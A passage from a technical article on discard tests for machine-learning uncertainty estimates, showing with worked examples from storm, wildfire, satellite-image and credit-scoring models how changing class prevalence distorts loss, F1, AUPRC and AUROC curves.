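| DI | 0.0030 | 0.0033 |
| Average distance from the ideal line on the spread–skill plot | 0.037 | 0.027 |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The first three rows favour quantile regression, but the discard test favours it only narrowly. The MF values differ by one step out of 19. Multiplying DI by 19 gives the total fall in error, about 0.057 for dropout and 0.063 for quantile regression. A larger starting error has more room to fall, so this small lead is weak evidence that quantile regression ranks its errors better.

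The last row, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), favours dropout. Haynes and colleagues took the conflict as a warning against relying on single-number summaries. A more specific reason to distrust this score here is that a useless forecast can beat both networks on it. For a forecast with no spread, the CRPS is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a storm and 0 otherwise. A forecast that always gives a storm probability of zero therefore scores 0 on 99.25% of pixels and 1 on the rest, for an average of 0.0075, which is better than either network's score.

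These networks date from 2023, and storm forecasting has since improved. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) describes StormScope, which learns from satellite, radar and lightning data over the continental United States. Its skill for strong radar echoes exceeded the operational state of the art by about 75% at 30 minutes ahead and 45% at two hours. But storms are still rare in such data, so the problem with the discard curve remains.

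### Most of the storms go first

Haynes and colleagues plotted how often storms occur in the retained pixels in an inset beside the dropout network's discard curve. Storms occur in 0.8% of all pixels and in 0.2% of those left after the most uncertain 10% are discarded.

In a sample of 100,000 pixels, 0.8% is 800 storm pixels. Removing 10,000 pixels leaves 90,000, and 0.2% of those is 180. The discarded tenth therefore contained 620 of the 800 storm pixels, or about 78%, whereas discarding pixels at random would have removed 10% of them. Because both percentages are rounded, the share could be from about 70% to 84%.

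This change lowers the error even for a forecaster with no skill at all. Suppose someone gives every pixel in the retained set the same storm probability, equal to the storm frequency q in that set. The mean cross-entropy is then

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

which is 0.047 at q = 0.008 and 0.014 at q = 0.002. The loss falls by about 70%, yet the forecaster never tells any two pixels apart. If storms keep getting rarer as the discard fraction grows, the loss keeps falling too, and the forecaster gets a perfect MF.

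The result changes little if the forecaster keeps its probability at 0.8% throughout, since a discard test keeps predictions fixed, instead of changing it at each step. Each storm pixel then has a loss of 4.83 and each storm-free pixel a loss of 0.008. The average loss still drops from 0.047 to 0.018, only because storm pixels make up a smaller share of those that remain.

This effect may account for much of the fall in the networks' own curves. If their error is cross-entropy in natural logarithms, the base-rate forecaster's fall of 0.032 over the first tenth is more than half of the dropout network's total fall of 0.057. Under the same assumption, the dropout network's error must start at 0.057 or higher, because cross-entropy cannot be negative. That is worse than the 0.047 that a constant forecast of 0.8% achieves. The training loss is a plausible cause, because extra credit for storms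 encourages a network to give probabilities above the true frequencies, though such a network could still be good at locating storms.

### Why spread follows probability

The inset shows that the dropout runs disagree most where storms are likely, partly because the mean probability limits the variance. If the runs give a pixel probabilities with mean μ, each probability lies between 0 and 1, so its square is no larger than the probability itself. The average square is then at most μ, and the variance, which is the average square minus μ², is at most μ(1 − μ). For a mean of 0.01 the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.10, while for a mean of 0.3 it can reach 0.46. The variance for a rare class therefore has to be small however much the runs disagree internally, an effect that Toure and Stephens (2026) call boundary suppression in *Not Just How Much, But Where*.

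The dropout network rarely had a spread above 0.04, so most pixels were probably well below that ceiling. Their spread can still depend on the predicted probability, because a classifier of this kind computes an unbounded number z and then converts it to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A small change in z changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. If z varies between runs by the same amount everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the spread in probability is about 0.005 where p is 0.01 and about 0.105 where p is 0.3. Sorting by spread is then the same as sorting by predicted probability, as long as the probabilities stay below one half.

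A case study from August 2018, during Tropical Depression Luis, shows the result on a map. Strong storms lay west of the depression's centre and weak storms to the east. Both networks correctly gave the strong storms higher probabilities, but they also gave them higher standard deviations. Haynes and colleagues considered this undesirable because weak storms are borderline cases that are harder to identify, so the networks should be less sure of them.

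Whether this is a fault depends on how predictable strong storms are. If the satellite images contain enough information to forecast them with a probability near 1, the spread should shrink again at that end of the scale, and a large spread would mean the network had missed some of that information. If the best possible forecast an hour ahead is only 0.4 for a strong storm and 0.1 for a weak one, the outcome is harder to predict at 0.4, and the network's ordering is reasonable.

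Quantile regression's 97.5th percentile was close to 100% at every pixel in the scene, with or without a storm. At the weak storms, this was far above its median, while dropout's median and 97.5th percentile were almost the same. Quantile regression therefore seems to do better on these storms than its standard deviation suggests, but the wide gap does not show that the network's uncertainty was specific to them.

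### What the falling curve still establishes

The curve does show that the spread contains information. By the same coin-flip reasoning as for dewpoint, an uninformative score would produce at least 18 falls out of 19 about once in 26,000 tests. The retained forecasts are also more accurate on average. The composition effect does not make that false, since even a perfect forecaster has a higher expected loss at a probability of 0.3 than at 0.002.

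The most uncertain tenth of the map contains about 78% of the storm pixels, so examining it by other means is an efficient use of a forecaster's time. But a forecaster who discards the network's predictions there without checking the area another way loses most of its storm forecasts and keeps a large area where "no storm" is nearly always right.

The curve does not show whether the spread can identify the network's mistakes among pixels that look equally stormy. Most people would expect an uncertainty estimate to do that.

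### Checks against a change in composition

We can try out the checks on an invented network that gives 2,000 of 100,000 pixels a storm probability of 0.3 and the other 98,000 a probability of 0.002. Both probabilities are exactly right, so the first group contains 600 storm pixels and the second 196. The network's spread is larger in the first group, so the analyst discards those 2,000 pixels first.

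| Measure | All pixels | After discarding 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Storm frequency | 0.80% | 0.20% |
| Mean cross-entropy, all pixels | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| Mean cross-entropy, storm pixels | 2.44 | 6.21 |
| Mean cross-entropy, storm-free pixels | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Mean cross-entropy of a base-rate forecast on the same pixels | 0.046 | 0.014 |

Prevalence is the share of positive cases in a set of inputs, which here is the storm frequency. Plotting it beside the discard-test curve at each discard fraction, as Haynes and colleagues did, takes almost no work and shows the problem immediately. Readers can also see when to be cautious about other scores, since F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve tend to fall as prevalence falls.

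In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) expressed the same idea as a ratio, the prevalence of the rarer class among accepted inputs divided by its overall prevalence. A ratio of 1 means the class mix has not changed. They tested 18 methods on seven datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the cases. At 70% coverage, the average ratio was below 0.5 for 11 of the methods. The dropout network over Taiwan had a ratio of about 0.25 at 90% coverage, so its class mix shifted more even though it discarded only 10% of cases rather than 30%.

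However, a steady prevalence does not guarantee a good score. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) reports experiments on small images in which one class was made artificially rare. With ordinary training, the classifier accepted the rare class last. Privacy-preserving training, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example, spread the rare class more evenly over the range of coverage. But accuracy on that class got worse, and when the class was rarest, the classifier often accepted its wrong answers on it before its right ones. A prevalence plot alone would have made the privately trained classifier look better than the ordinary one.

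Separate curves for storm and storm-free pixels keep changes in the mix of the two from affecting the results. For the forecaster who always says 0.8%, both curves are flat, and the apparent improvement disappears. For the invented network, the storm-free curve falls, but the storm curve rises from 2.44 to 6.21.

That rise occurs even though the invented network's probabilities are exactly right, so it is not evidence of a defect. Discarding the pixels with high probabilities leaves only storms to which the network gave low probabilities, and their losses are large. The storm curve therefore measures the harm that discarding does to someone who cares about storms. It is less useful for judging the uncertainty score, because selecting pixels even partly by their storm probability produces some of the same rise. The curve is also noisy at high discard fractions, where few storm pixels remain.

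One check compares the network with a base-rate forecast on the same retained pixels. On all pixels, the invented network's loss is 57% of the base-rate forecast's. After the discard, the network's error is 45% lower, but the two losses are equal because the network gives all the remaining pixels the same probability. This comparison is the most informative of the checks for a user who wants to know whether the retained forecasts add anything.

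Pugnana and colleagues used a version for counted errors, dividing a classifier's error rate by that of a rule that always predicts the more common class, on the same accepted inputs. Averaged over their two-class datasets, the ratio for the plain top-class probability fell from about 0.49 at 99% coverage to 0.36 at 70%, so discarding improved the classifier by more than the change in composition can explain. For one of the weaker methods, the ratio fell only from 0.54 to 0.53, so nearly all of any fall in its raw error came from the remaining inputs being easier.

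The reference forecast has a slight advantage if it uses the storm frequency of the retained test pixels, because that frequency isn't known in advance. It is fairer to take the frequency from validation data at the same uncertainty cutoff. The comparison also doesn't measure how well the score separates stormy regions from calm ones, so it tests the retained forecasts more than the ranking.

Balancing the dataset also weakens the effect, but the test then provides little information about performance in the storm-free conditions that an operational system mostly encounters. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Uncertainty Estimation* applied the discard test to a dataset in which 58% of the cases were new storms, because the researchers had removed many of the storm-free ones. They measured error with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between probability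 and outcome. A base-rate forecast scores 0.244 when 58% of the cases are storms and 0.250 when half are, so modest shifts in composition hardly affect the score. But in a case study over South Dakota, the ensembles with the best scores on the balanced data generalised poorly to clear areas where no storm formed.

The analyst already has the mean probability for every pixel and can draw a second discard curve sorted by it. If sorting by spread doesn't give a lower curve, the spread across the 100 dropout runs ranks the errors no better than their average does. In the invented example, the two orders are identical. Where some probabilities exceed one half, the entropy of the mean prediction is a fairer comparison, because sorting by probability would discard a confident storm forecast of 0.95 first. This check comes closest to answering the question that the Taiwan curves leave open. Plain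 probabilities are hard to beat. In the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues, a single network's top-class probability was among the two best methods on average.

Toure and Stephens compared ten sorting keys on photographs of the retina. For each key, they measured the share of serious cases among the retained photographs that the network had classified as safe. This share averaged 0.604 over all coverages with entropy as the key and 0.650 with the summed variance of the serious classes, so the measure of disagreement did worse than the plain prediction. They then divided each class's variance by twice its mean probability, to offset boundary suppression, and used the larger value of the two serious classes as the key. This lowered the average to 0.285.

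The correction may help less with storms. If the runs disagree equally about z, the variance at a probability of 0.3 is about 450 times the variance at 0.01. Dividing by the mean cuts the ratio to 15, but the forecast of 0.3 still ranks as more uncertain. The gain also depended on how Toure and Stephens obtained their uncertainty. When they switched to dropout, the corrected score averaged 0.419, barely better than the 0.425 for mutual information. Mutual information is a standard measure of disagreement that does not single out the serious classes.

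## Wildfire danger judged by loss, F1 and AUPRC

Over Taiwan, discarding the uncertain pixels removed most of the storms, which lowered the average loss. Other measures of performance get worse under the same change. Kondylatos and colleagues found this in 2025 when they applied the discard test to forecasts of wildfire danger around the Mediterranean. Their best model's average loss fell at every step, but its F1 and AUPRC rose at first and then dropped steeply because few fires remained in the retained set.

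### Forecasting fires a day ahead

The network predicts whether a given square kilometre will be in danger of fire the next day, using 45 days of weather, vegetation and soil moisture data, along with fixed features such as elevation and distance from roads. Each positive example is a place and day where a wildfire started. Each positive has two negatives, drawn at random from places at least 62 km from any known ignition and matched for land cover. Kondylatos and colleagues trained on the years 2006 to 2019, used 2020 for validation and tested on 2021 and 2022.

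The basic model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes sequences and outputs a probability of fire. The aleatoric-only version outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each class's raw score. It then draws 1,000 noisy scores, converts each one into a probability, and uses the variance of those probabilities as the uncertainty score.

Three other versions capture epistemic uncertainty: the dropout network, the ensemble of ten, and Bayes by Backpropagation (BBB). BBB replaces every weight in the network with a normal distribution, and training adjusts the mean and standard deviation of each. Its forecast averages 50 predictions, each made with freshly drawn weights.

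Aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty can also be calculated from noisy scores. Suppose two networks each produce two noisy scores for one place, 0.2 and 0.4 from the first and 0.6 and 0.8 from the second. The variance within each network is 0.01, which is the aleatoric part. The networks' averages, 0.3 and 0.7, have a variance of 0.04, which is the epistemic part. The two parts add up to 0.05, the variance of all four scores, and Kondylatos and colleagues used this total for sorting.

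The table shows the versions that include the noisy scores. Precision is the share of predicted fires that were real, recall is the share of real fires that the network predicted, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Fall in loss after discarding 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric only | 0.789 | 0.751 | 0.770 | Falls at first, rises slightly late |
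| Dropout | 0.787 | 0.755 | 0.771 | 0.26 |
| Ensemble | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.777 | 0.31 |
| BBB | 0.753 | 0.820 | 0.785 | 0.33 |

If exactly a third of the test inputs are fires, these figures imply that all four models are right about 85% of the time. They differ much more in how well their uncertainty ranks their errors.

### What the loss curves measure

Kondylatos and colleagues used ten discard fractions. The loss of all three epistemic models fell at every step, which gives an MF of 1. Without the noisy scores, discarding 20% lowered the loss by 0.29 for BBB, 0.23 for dropout and 0.34 for the ensemble. Adding the aleatoric part therefore helped BBB and dropout slightly and hurt the ensemble.

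These falls are surprisingly large. The epistemic models had a DI of 0.14 or 0.15, which adds up to a fall of about 1.3 over nine steps, so their loss must have started at least that high. Yet forecasting a fire probability of one third everywhere gives a cross-entropy of only 0.64. BBB was also well calibrated, with an average gap of one percentage point between its confidence and its accuracy, and a calibrated two-class forecast has an expected cross-entropy of at most ln 2, or 0.69.

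The plotted loss is therefore almost certainly not a plain average of cross-entropies. It most likely uses the same weights as the training loss, which Kondylatos and colleagues weighted by burned area so that large fires would count for more. They don't say whether they kept those weights for the discard test.

Such weights make the curve more sensitive to removing fires from the retained set. Suppose every fire has a weight of 5 and every non-fire a weight of 1, and the average cross-entropy before weighting is 0.4 for both classes. If one in three inputs is a fire, the mean weighted loss is 0.93. If fires make up only 5% of the retained set, it falls to 0.48, even though the forecasts for each class have not improved. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of inputs would keep the loss at 0.4 in both cases.

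The reported falls also limit how concentrated the loss could have been. If BBB's loss started at L, the most uncertain fifth of the inputs contributed a fraction 0.2 + 0.264/L of the total. With L at 1.3 or more, that is at most about 40%, or twice what random discarding would remove. The ranking is clearly informative, but most of the weighted loss remained after that fifth was discarded.

Kondylatos and colleagues plotted the uncertainties of the aleatoric-only model's wrong predictions and found two peaks, with almost half of the errors at low uncertainty. This explains the model's late rise fairly directly, because those errors stay in the test until late, when each one counts for more in an average over fewer predictions.

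They conclude that epistemic uncertainty is crucial for reliable estimates on this task. But part of the problem may be how they measured aleatoric uncertainty. They used the variance across draws, which is near zero when every draw gives a probability close to 0.5. Comparing this variance with the entropy of the average probability would show whether the aleatoric-only network lacked the information or the variance didn't reflect it.

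### F1 and AUPRC rise, then collapse

Kondylatos and colleagues repeated the test using F1 and AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, instead of the loss. AUPRC summarises precision across all the probability thresholds a user might set for issuing a fire warning. Higher is better for both metrics, so if the uncertainty ranking is informative, both should rise as the most uncertain predictions are discarded.

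All the models improved at first. BBB's F1 rose from 78.5% to about 86% with the most uncertain 20% of predictions discarded, and to 93.6% with 60% discarded. Beyond that it dropped steeply, as it did for dropout and the ensemble. AUPRC followed the same pattern. The aleatoric-only model was more stable on both measures.

The share of fires in the retained set, shown in inset plots, fell steadily for the three epistemic models and changed less for the aleatoric-only one. Kondylatos and colleagues attribute the late drops to the scarcity of fires, since a few errors on a small class can change the metrics substantially.

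F1 can be written in terms of counts, which makes the mechanism easier to see. Let T be the number of correctly predicted fires and E the number of errors of both kinds, missed fires and false alarms. Then

F1 = 2T/(2T + E).

Correctly predicted non-fires do not appear in this formula. F1 depends only on the ratio E/T, which for BBB fell from about 0.55 on the full test set to about 0.14 with 60% discarded, or from about 55 errors per 100 correctly predicted fires to about 14.

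Removing a batch raises F1 when the batch has a higher ratio of errors to correctly predicted fires than the retained set. It lowers the error rate when the batch has a higher error rate than the retained set. A batch can meet one condition without meeting the other. Suppose 1,000 retained inputs consist of 200 correctly predicted fires, 700 correctly predicted non-fires and 100 errors, and the next batch to be discarded from them contains 80 of the correctly predicted fires and 20 of the errors. The error rate is 20% in the batch and 10% in the whole set, so discarding the batch lowers the error rate to 8.9%. But F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.75, because the batch has one error for every four correctly predicted fires, compared with one for every two in the whole set.

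### The effect of prevalence alone

Mean loss is an average over inputs, and discarding some inputs doesn't change the loss on the others. F1 and AUPRC aren't averages of per-input scores. Both use precision, the fraction of predicted fires that are real, which changes when discarding inputs changes the ratio of fires to non-fires.

This example uses an invented classifier with the same recall and false-positive rate at every prevalence. At its usual threshold, it detects 80% of fires and gives a false alarm for 10% of non-fires. AUPRC also depends on its behaviour at other thresholds, so we assume that the false-positive rate at recall r is r^10.3, which gives 0.1 at a recall of 0.8.

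| Share of fires | Error rate | F1 | F1 if every input is called a fire | AUPRC | AUPRC of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 13.3% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 12.0% | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 11.0% | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 10.5% | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 10.1% | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

The error rate improves slightly down the table, but F1 drops sharply. The classifier produces one false alarm for every four correct warnings at a prevalence of one third, but more than two for every correct warning at 5%, because there are many more non-fires to misclassify.

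AUPRC falls more slowly in this example. Its chance level is the prevalence, because a random ranking has that expected precision at every threshold. An AUPRC of 0.74 is therefore respectable when 5% of the inputs are fires but mediocre when a third are. The chance level differs at every point on a discard curve of raw AUPRC, so the curve's height is hard to interpret without also showing the prevalence.

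In a real discard test, recall and the false-positive rate also change, and an informative ranking should improve both. F1 rises as long as that improvement outweighs the effect of the falling share of fires. With a recall of 0.8, the invented classifier would have to cut its false-positive rate from 10% to about 1% to keep F1 at 0.80 once fires make up only 5% of the retained set. BBB evidently improved fast enough up to a discard fraction of 0.6, but stopped doing so soon after.

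Neither F1 nor AUPRC works once all the fires have been discarded. Recall is then zero divided by zero, and so is F1 if there are no false alarms. If the software replaces an undefined value with zero, the plot shows a sudden failure even though the model may be making no mistakes.

Kondylatos and colleagues also make an AUPRC comparison that differences in prevalence don't distort. They trained a separate BBB network for each lead time from one to ten days and tested all ten on the same places and days. The share of fires was therefore the same for each network, so the 8% fall in AUPRC from a one-day to a ten-day lead time reflects weaker forecasts.

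The 2:1 ratio is artificial. The full record has about one fire for every two million combinations of place and day without one. If BBB's recall and false-positive rate carried over unchanged, only about three in a million of its warnings would coincide with a recorded fire. Its F1 of 0.785 and the peak of 93.6% are useful for comparing models on this dataset, but not for estimating how often a warning would be right in daily use.

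### Are fires epistemically more uncertain?

Kondylatos and colleagues take the falling share of fires as evidence that fires have higher epistemic uncertainty than non-fires, probably because the conditions that precede them are more varied. They suggest adding fires to the training data could help. The results from the aleatoric-only model partly support this, because it discarded fires early to a lesser extent.

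But the early removal of fires is difficult to attribute to epistemic uncertainty, because the epistemic models in these plots sorted inputs by total uncertainty. Kondylatos and colleagues found that the aleatoric part was generally larger than the epistemic part on this task. In the BBB network, the two parts also had a rank correlation of 0.91, so sorting by either would give a similar order.

The predicted probabilities may also contribute. Many non-fires come from seasons when a fire is very unlikely, and the network can give them a probability close to zero, which forces the variance to be small. Fires rarely look as clear-cut. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same limit on the variance applies to the aleatoric-only model.

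A more direct test would sort one network's inputs by epistemic uncertainty alone, then by aleatoric uncertainty alone, and plot the share of fires for each ordering. The ensemble suits this test better than BBB because its two uncertainties are less correlated, at 0.77. The explanation would be much more convincing if only discarding by epistemic uncertainty removed fires early.

Kondylatos and colleagues argue that the epistemic and aleatoric parts carry different information where it matters most, among the most uncertain inputs. For BBB, they report that the rank correlation between the two parts turned negative there, at −0.56. (Their caption describes removing those inputs, but the percentile labels and their conclusion fit keeping only those.) However, choosing inputs by the sum of two quantities tends to produce a negative correlation between them. The variance of a probability cannot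 exceed 0.25, so for an input near that limit, a larger epistemic part leaves less room for an aleatoric one. The negative correlation is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to separate the two.

### How to read a late drop

A late drop in F1 does show that the model's most certain predictions include few correctly predicted fires relative to its remaining errors. This matters to anyone who plans to act only on those predictions. Fires make up 33% of all inputs at the start. Suppose they make up 20% of the inputs that remain after 60% are discarded. The retained fires are then 8% of all inputs, so about three quarters of the fires have been discarded, and the F1 of the retained set does not count them as missed.

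Kondylatos and colleagues warn that excluding uncertain predictions may lead to missed detections in vulnerable areas. They describe a July 2022 fire near Madrid that burned 868 hectares. BBB predicted fairly low danger at the ignition point, with high uncertainty. Discarding this poor forecast would be correct for the ranking, but somebody would still have to watch the area. For the August 2021 fire on the Greek island of Evia, which burned about 50,000 hectares, the network predicted high danger with low uncertainty.

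A late drop in F1 does not show that the ranking has failed. BBB's loss kept falling over the same discard fractions at which its F1 collapsed. The falling loss does not prove that the ranking was good there either, because removing fires from the retained samples lowers a weighted loss as well as F1. The two curves can diverge without any change in how well the score separates right predictions from wrong ones.

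The aleatoric-only model's uncertainty was the worst of the four at identifying errors, so its steadier F1 is also not a good reason to prefer it. Its F1 curve looks the most stable at the right-hand end of the plot largely because the samples left after discarding had a more even mix of fires and non-fires.

The analyst can separate the two effects by computing recall and the false-positive rate on the retained set, then calculating the F1 they would give at the original prevalence. When fires make up 5% of the retained set, the invented classifier has a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 1%. Its raw F1 is 0.80, the same as at the start. At the original prevalence of one third, those rates would give an F1 of 0.88, an improvement that the change in mix had hidden.

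This correction depends on having enough fires left to estimate recall. With ten fires and a true recall of 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.13, so it could easily be 0.7 or 0.9. Printing the number of retained fires under the curve would show readers where it becomes unreliable.

### Scoring uncertainty against correctness

Kondylatos and colleagues also used a check that discards no predictions. They labelled each prediction correct or incorrect and used AUROC to measure how well the uncertainty separated the two groups over the whole test set. This AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, so uninformative uncertainty gives an AUROC of 0.5.

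They also computed an AUPRC, this time with correct predictions as the positive class. Its chance level is the share of correct predictions, about 0.85 for every model here. The last column shows what fraction of the gap between that level and a perfect score of 1 each model closes.

| Model, with aleatoric part | AUROC | AUPRC | Share of the distance from chance to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric only | 0.658 | 0.889 | 26% |
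| Dropout | 0.716 | 0.938 | 59% |
| Ensemble | 0.785 | 0.956 | 70% |
| BBB | 0.809 | 0.960 | 73% |

An AUPRC of 0.889 is less impressive when compared with 0.85. The aleatoric-only model scores well below BBB after rescaling, although their raw values are close.

Treating errors as the positive class would have made the differences more visible, because the chance level would be 0.15. Suppose 1,000 predictions include 150 errors, and the 200 most uncertain predictions include 80 of them. The error rate in that group is 40%, almost three times the overall rate. Under the same ranking, the other 800 predictions are 91% correct, only slightly above the overall 85%.

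These scores use the whole test set, so they avoid the problems of a shrinking sample and a changing mix. But an uncertainty measure can still beat chance using only the predicted class, because BBB is wrong more often when it predicts a fire than when it predicts none. From the precision and recall above, about 60% of BBB's errors are predicted fires, compared with 32% of its correct predictions. A measure that only flags predicted fires would therefore have an AUROC of ½(1 + 0.60 − 0.32), or 0.64. BBB's 0.809 is well above this, which is good evidence that its uncertainty does more than identify the predicted class.

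The plain network is missing from the comparison because Kondylatos and colleagues treated it as having no uncertainty estimate. Its top-class probability would have served as one, and that baseline was hard to beat in the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues. The nearest substitute is a comparison by confidence level, in which BBB's F1 was up to 5 percentage points higher than the plain network's among predictions with confidence above 0.9. But the plain network was overconfident and put a large share of its predictions near 1, so the two models' high-confidence groups contained different inputs. A discard curve would compare the models at equal coverage.

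Scores of this kind become unstable when almost every prediction is correct. Kondylatos and colleagues studied uncertainty scores transferred between image collections. Under their most lenient definition, an image counted as correct if the image the network rated most similar shared at least one land-cover label with it. For colour satellite images of Europe, 99.5% to 99.8% of images counted as correct. The AUROC of four networks ranged from 0.43 to 0.54, and they caution that such values are harder to interpret with so few failures. AUPRC would not help because its chance level would be above 0.99.

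### Discard tests on satellite images

In *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation*, Kondylatos, Bountos and colleagues (2025) applied the aleatoric method to four tasks. They again used ten discard fractions, with the loss as the error measure.

| Task | MF |
|---|---|
| Labelling land cover in European satellite images | 1 |
| Outlining landslides in radar images of Hokkaido, Japan | 0.78 |
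| Detecting ground deformation at volcanoes | 0.44 |
| Forecasting next-day wildfire danger around Greece | 1 |

The Greek test used the same method, type of network and ratio of two negatives to one positive as the Mediterranean test, but its aleatoric-only loss never rose. A late rise is therefore not inevitable with aleatoric uncertainty. The Greek negatives came from days without a fire anywhere in the region, which may have made them easier to recognise.

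The MF was perfect even though uncertainty separated correct from incorrect predictions mainly among the non-fires. Among the actual fires in the Greek data, uncertainty was low overall and barely differed between correct and incorrect predictions. A separate discard curve for each class would have shown this.

For volcanoes, the test set had 547 images with ground deformation and 6,990 without. Kondylatos and colleagues report that the loss rose slightly after they discarded more than half of the images, then fell again at the end. They describe the rise as closer to a plateau and attribute it to the class imbalance, because most images show no deformation and the network classifies them with high confidence and low loss.

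An MF of 0.44 means the loss rose at five of the nine steps. If the discard fractions ran from 0 to 0.9, only four steps lie beyond the halfway point, so at least one rise must have come earlier. An uninformative score would get an MF of 0.44 or lower half the time. The five rises are hard to reconcile with the paper's general statement that the loss decreased consistently on all the tasks.

Even so, the ranking may have been useful. Deformation appears in only 7% of the images, so the first discarded tenth could have contained most of the difficult cases and most of the loss. The remaining losses would then be tiny, and small differences between them would determine whether each step counted as a rise. The positive DI is consistent with this account.

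Imbalance alone cannot make the loss rise, however. Some images with larger losses must also have had low uncertainty. Suppose about 3,770 images remain at the halfway point and their losses add up to 10, nearly all from two confident mistakes. The mean loss is then 0.0027. If both mistakes remain after 80% of the images have been discarded, the mean is 0.0066. Imbalance makes the curve sensitive to confident mistakes because the other images add almost nothing to the loss. Such mistakes could be false alarms, since the network gave fairly low uncertainty to images without deformation even when it misclassified them.

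The loss has to match what the uncertainty score describes, and an image's loss can be defined in more than one way. In the study of transferred scores, Kondylatos and colleagues gave each image a single uncertainty, while the task-specific model labelled every pixel. They first defined an image's loss as the average loss over its pixels and tested 200 discard fractions. The loss generally fell as they discarded images, provided the uncertainty module had learned from satellite or aerial images. The exception was Flair, a set of aerial photographs of France, where a module trained on ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs, gave the best scores.

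They then redefined the loss of an image as the loss of its worst pixel. The modules trained on satellite and aerial images now produced nearly ideal curves on Flair, and the ImageNet module failed. Redefining the loss can change which images should be discarded first. For example, suppose two images have 100 pixels each. The first has a loss of 5 at one pixel and 0.01 at the other 99, so its average is about 0.06 and its maximum is 5. The second has a loss of 0.2 at every pixel, so its average and maximum are both 0.2. The first image should be discarded before the second if the loss is the maximum, but after it if the loss is the average.

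Kondylatos and colleagues concluded that a single uncertainty for a whole image can be unreliable, and then estimated it for small patches. The new loss is reasonable for a user who wants to find images with a badly misread area. But they chose it after seeing the first curves, so the good result on Flair needs confirmation on other data. The average loss is still the relevant measure for someone who needs a land-cover map to be accurate overall, and the ImageNet module did best on it.

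## Credit scoring judged by the area under the ROC curve

F1 and AUPRC can drop late in a discard test because positives become rare in the retained set. AUROC does not depend on prevalence in that way, but it can also fall even when the uncertainty score ranks errors correctly. This matters in credit scoring, where lenders care about AUROC and most borrowers repay.

### Why lenders care about order

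A credit model estimates the probability that a borrower will default, so defaults are the positive class. The lender chooses a cutoff probability to suit its profit margins and moves it when conditions change. A cutoff of 0.5 is of little use to lenders. If 7% of borrowers default, few borrowers will have an estimated probability above 0.5, and a loan can lose money at a much lower probability. A model that ranks borrowers well is useful at many cutoffs.

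Bank supervisors treat order and calibration separately. Many European banks use internal models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Under the European Central Bank's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019), these banks must report each default model's AUROC and compare it with the value from the model's initial validation. A separate test compares predicted and observed defaults in each rating grade. The ECB (2026) expects banks to validate every internal model annually.

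The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every cutoff. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting as half. With n⁺ defaulters and n⁻ borrowers who repaid, there are n⁺ × n⁻ such pairs, and AUROC is the share of them in the right order.

A single borrower therefore has no individual loss. Discarding one defaulter removes n⁻ pairs, and the effect on AUROC depends on which other borrowers remain. AUROC is the average, over all positives, of the share of negatives that each one outscores. Removing a positive raises AUROC exactly when its share is below the current AUROC. Removing a negative raises AUROC exactly when the share of positives that outscore it is below the current AUROC. These shares change as the retained set shrinks, so the analyst cannot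 sort the inputs by loss once and keep that order, as in the oracle ranking for an ordinary loss.

### Six borrowers

Suppose two borrowers who defaulted have scores of 0.45 and 0.20, and four who repaid have scores of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. There are eight pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. Seven are in the right order, with the defaulter scoring higher, but the defaulter at 0.20 scores below the repayer at 0.30. Discarding by top-class uncertainty removes the borrower nearest 0.5 first, which here is the defaulter at 0.45.

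| Retained set | Accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 | Mean cross-entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 4/6 | 0.50 | 7/8 |
| Without the defaulter at 0.45 | 4/5 | 0.43 | 3/4 |
| Also without the repayer at 0.30 | 3/4 | 0.45 | 1 |

AUROC moves in the opposite direction to the other two measures at both steps. The defaulter at 0.45 counts as an error because the score is below 0.5, so discarding that case improves accuracy. But it lowers AUROC, because the defaulter scores higher than everyone who repaid and the discard removes four correctly ordered pairs. The repayer at 0.30 is a correct prediction with a fairly small loss, but it is in the only misordered pair, so discarding it raises AUROC.

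### Which scores to discard for AUROC

In *AUC-based Selective Classification*, Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022) looked for a discard rule that suits AUROC. They derived one condition for positives and another for negatives. Removing an example that meets the condition for its class raises AUROC.

The condition for positives uses the rank r of an input, counted from the lowest score. Discarding a positive raises AUROC if

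r ≤ AUROC × n⁻.

An input at rank r has r − 1 others below it, so it outscores at most r − 1 negatives. If the condition holds, its share of outscored negatives must be below AUROC. For a negative with t positives above it, the condition is

t/n⁺ ≤ AUROC − 1/n⁺.

This is slightly stricter than necessary, because t/n⁺ only has to be below AUROC. The difference is negligible with thousands of defaulters, but it matters with only two. For the repayer at 0.30, t/n⁺ is 1/2 and the right-hand side is 3/8, so the condition fails even though discarding that borrower raises AUROC to 1.

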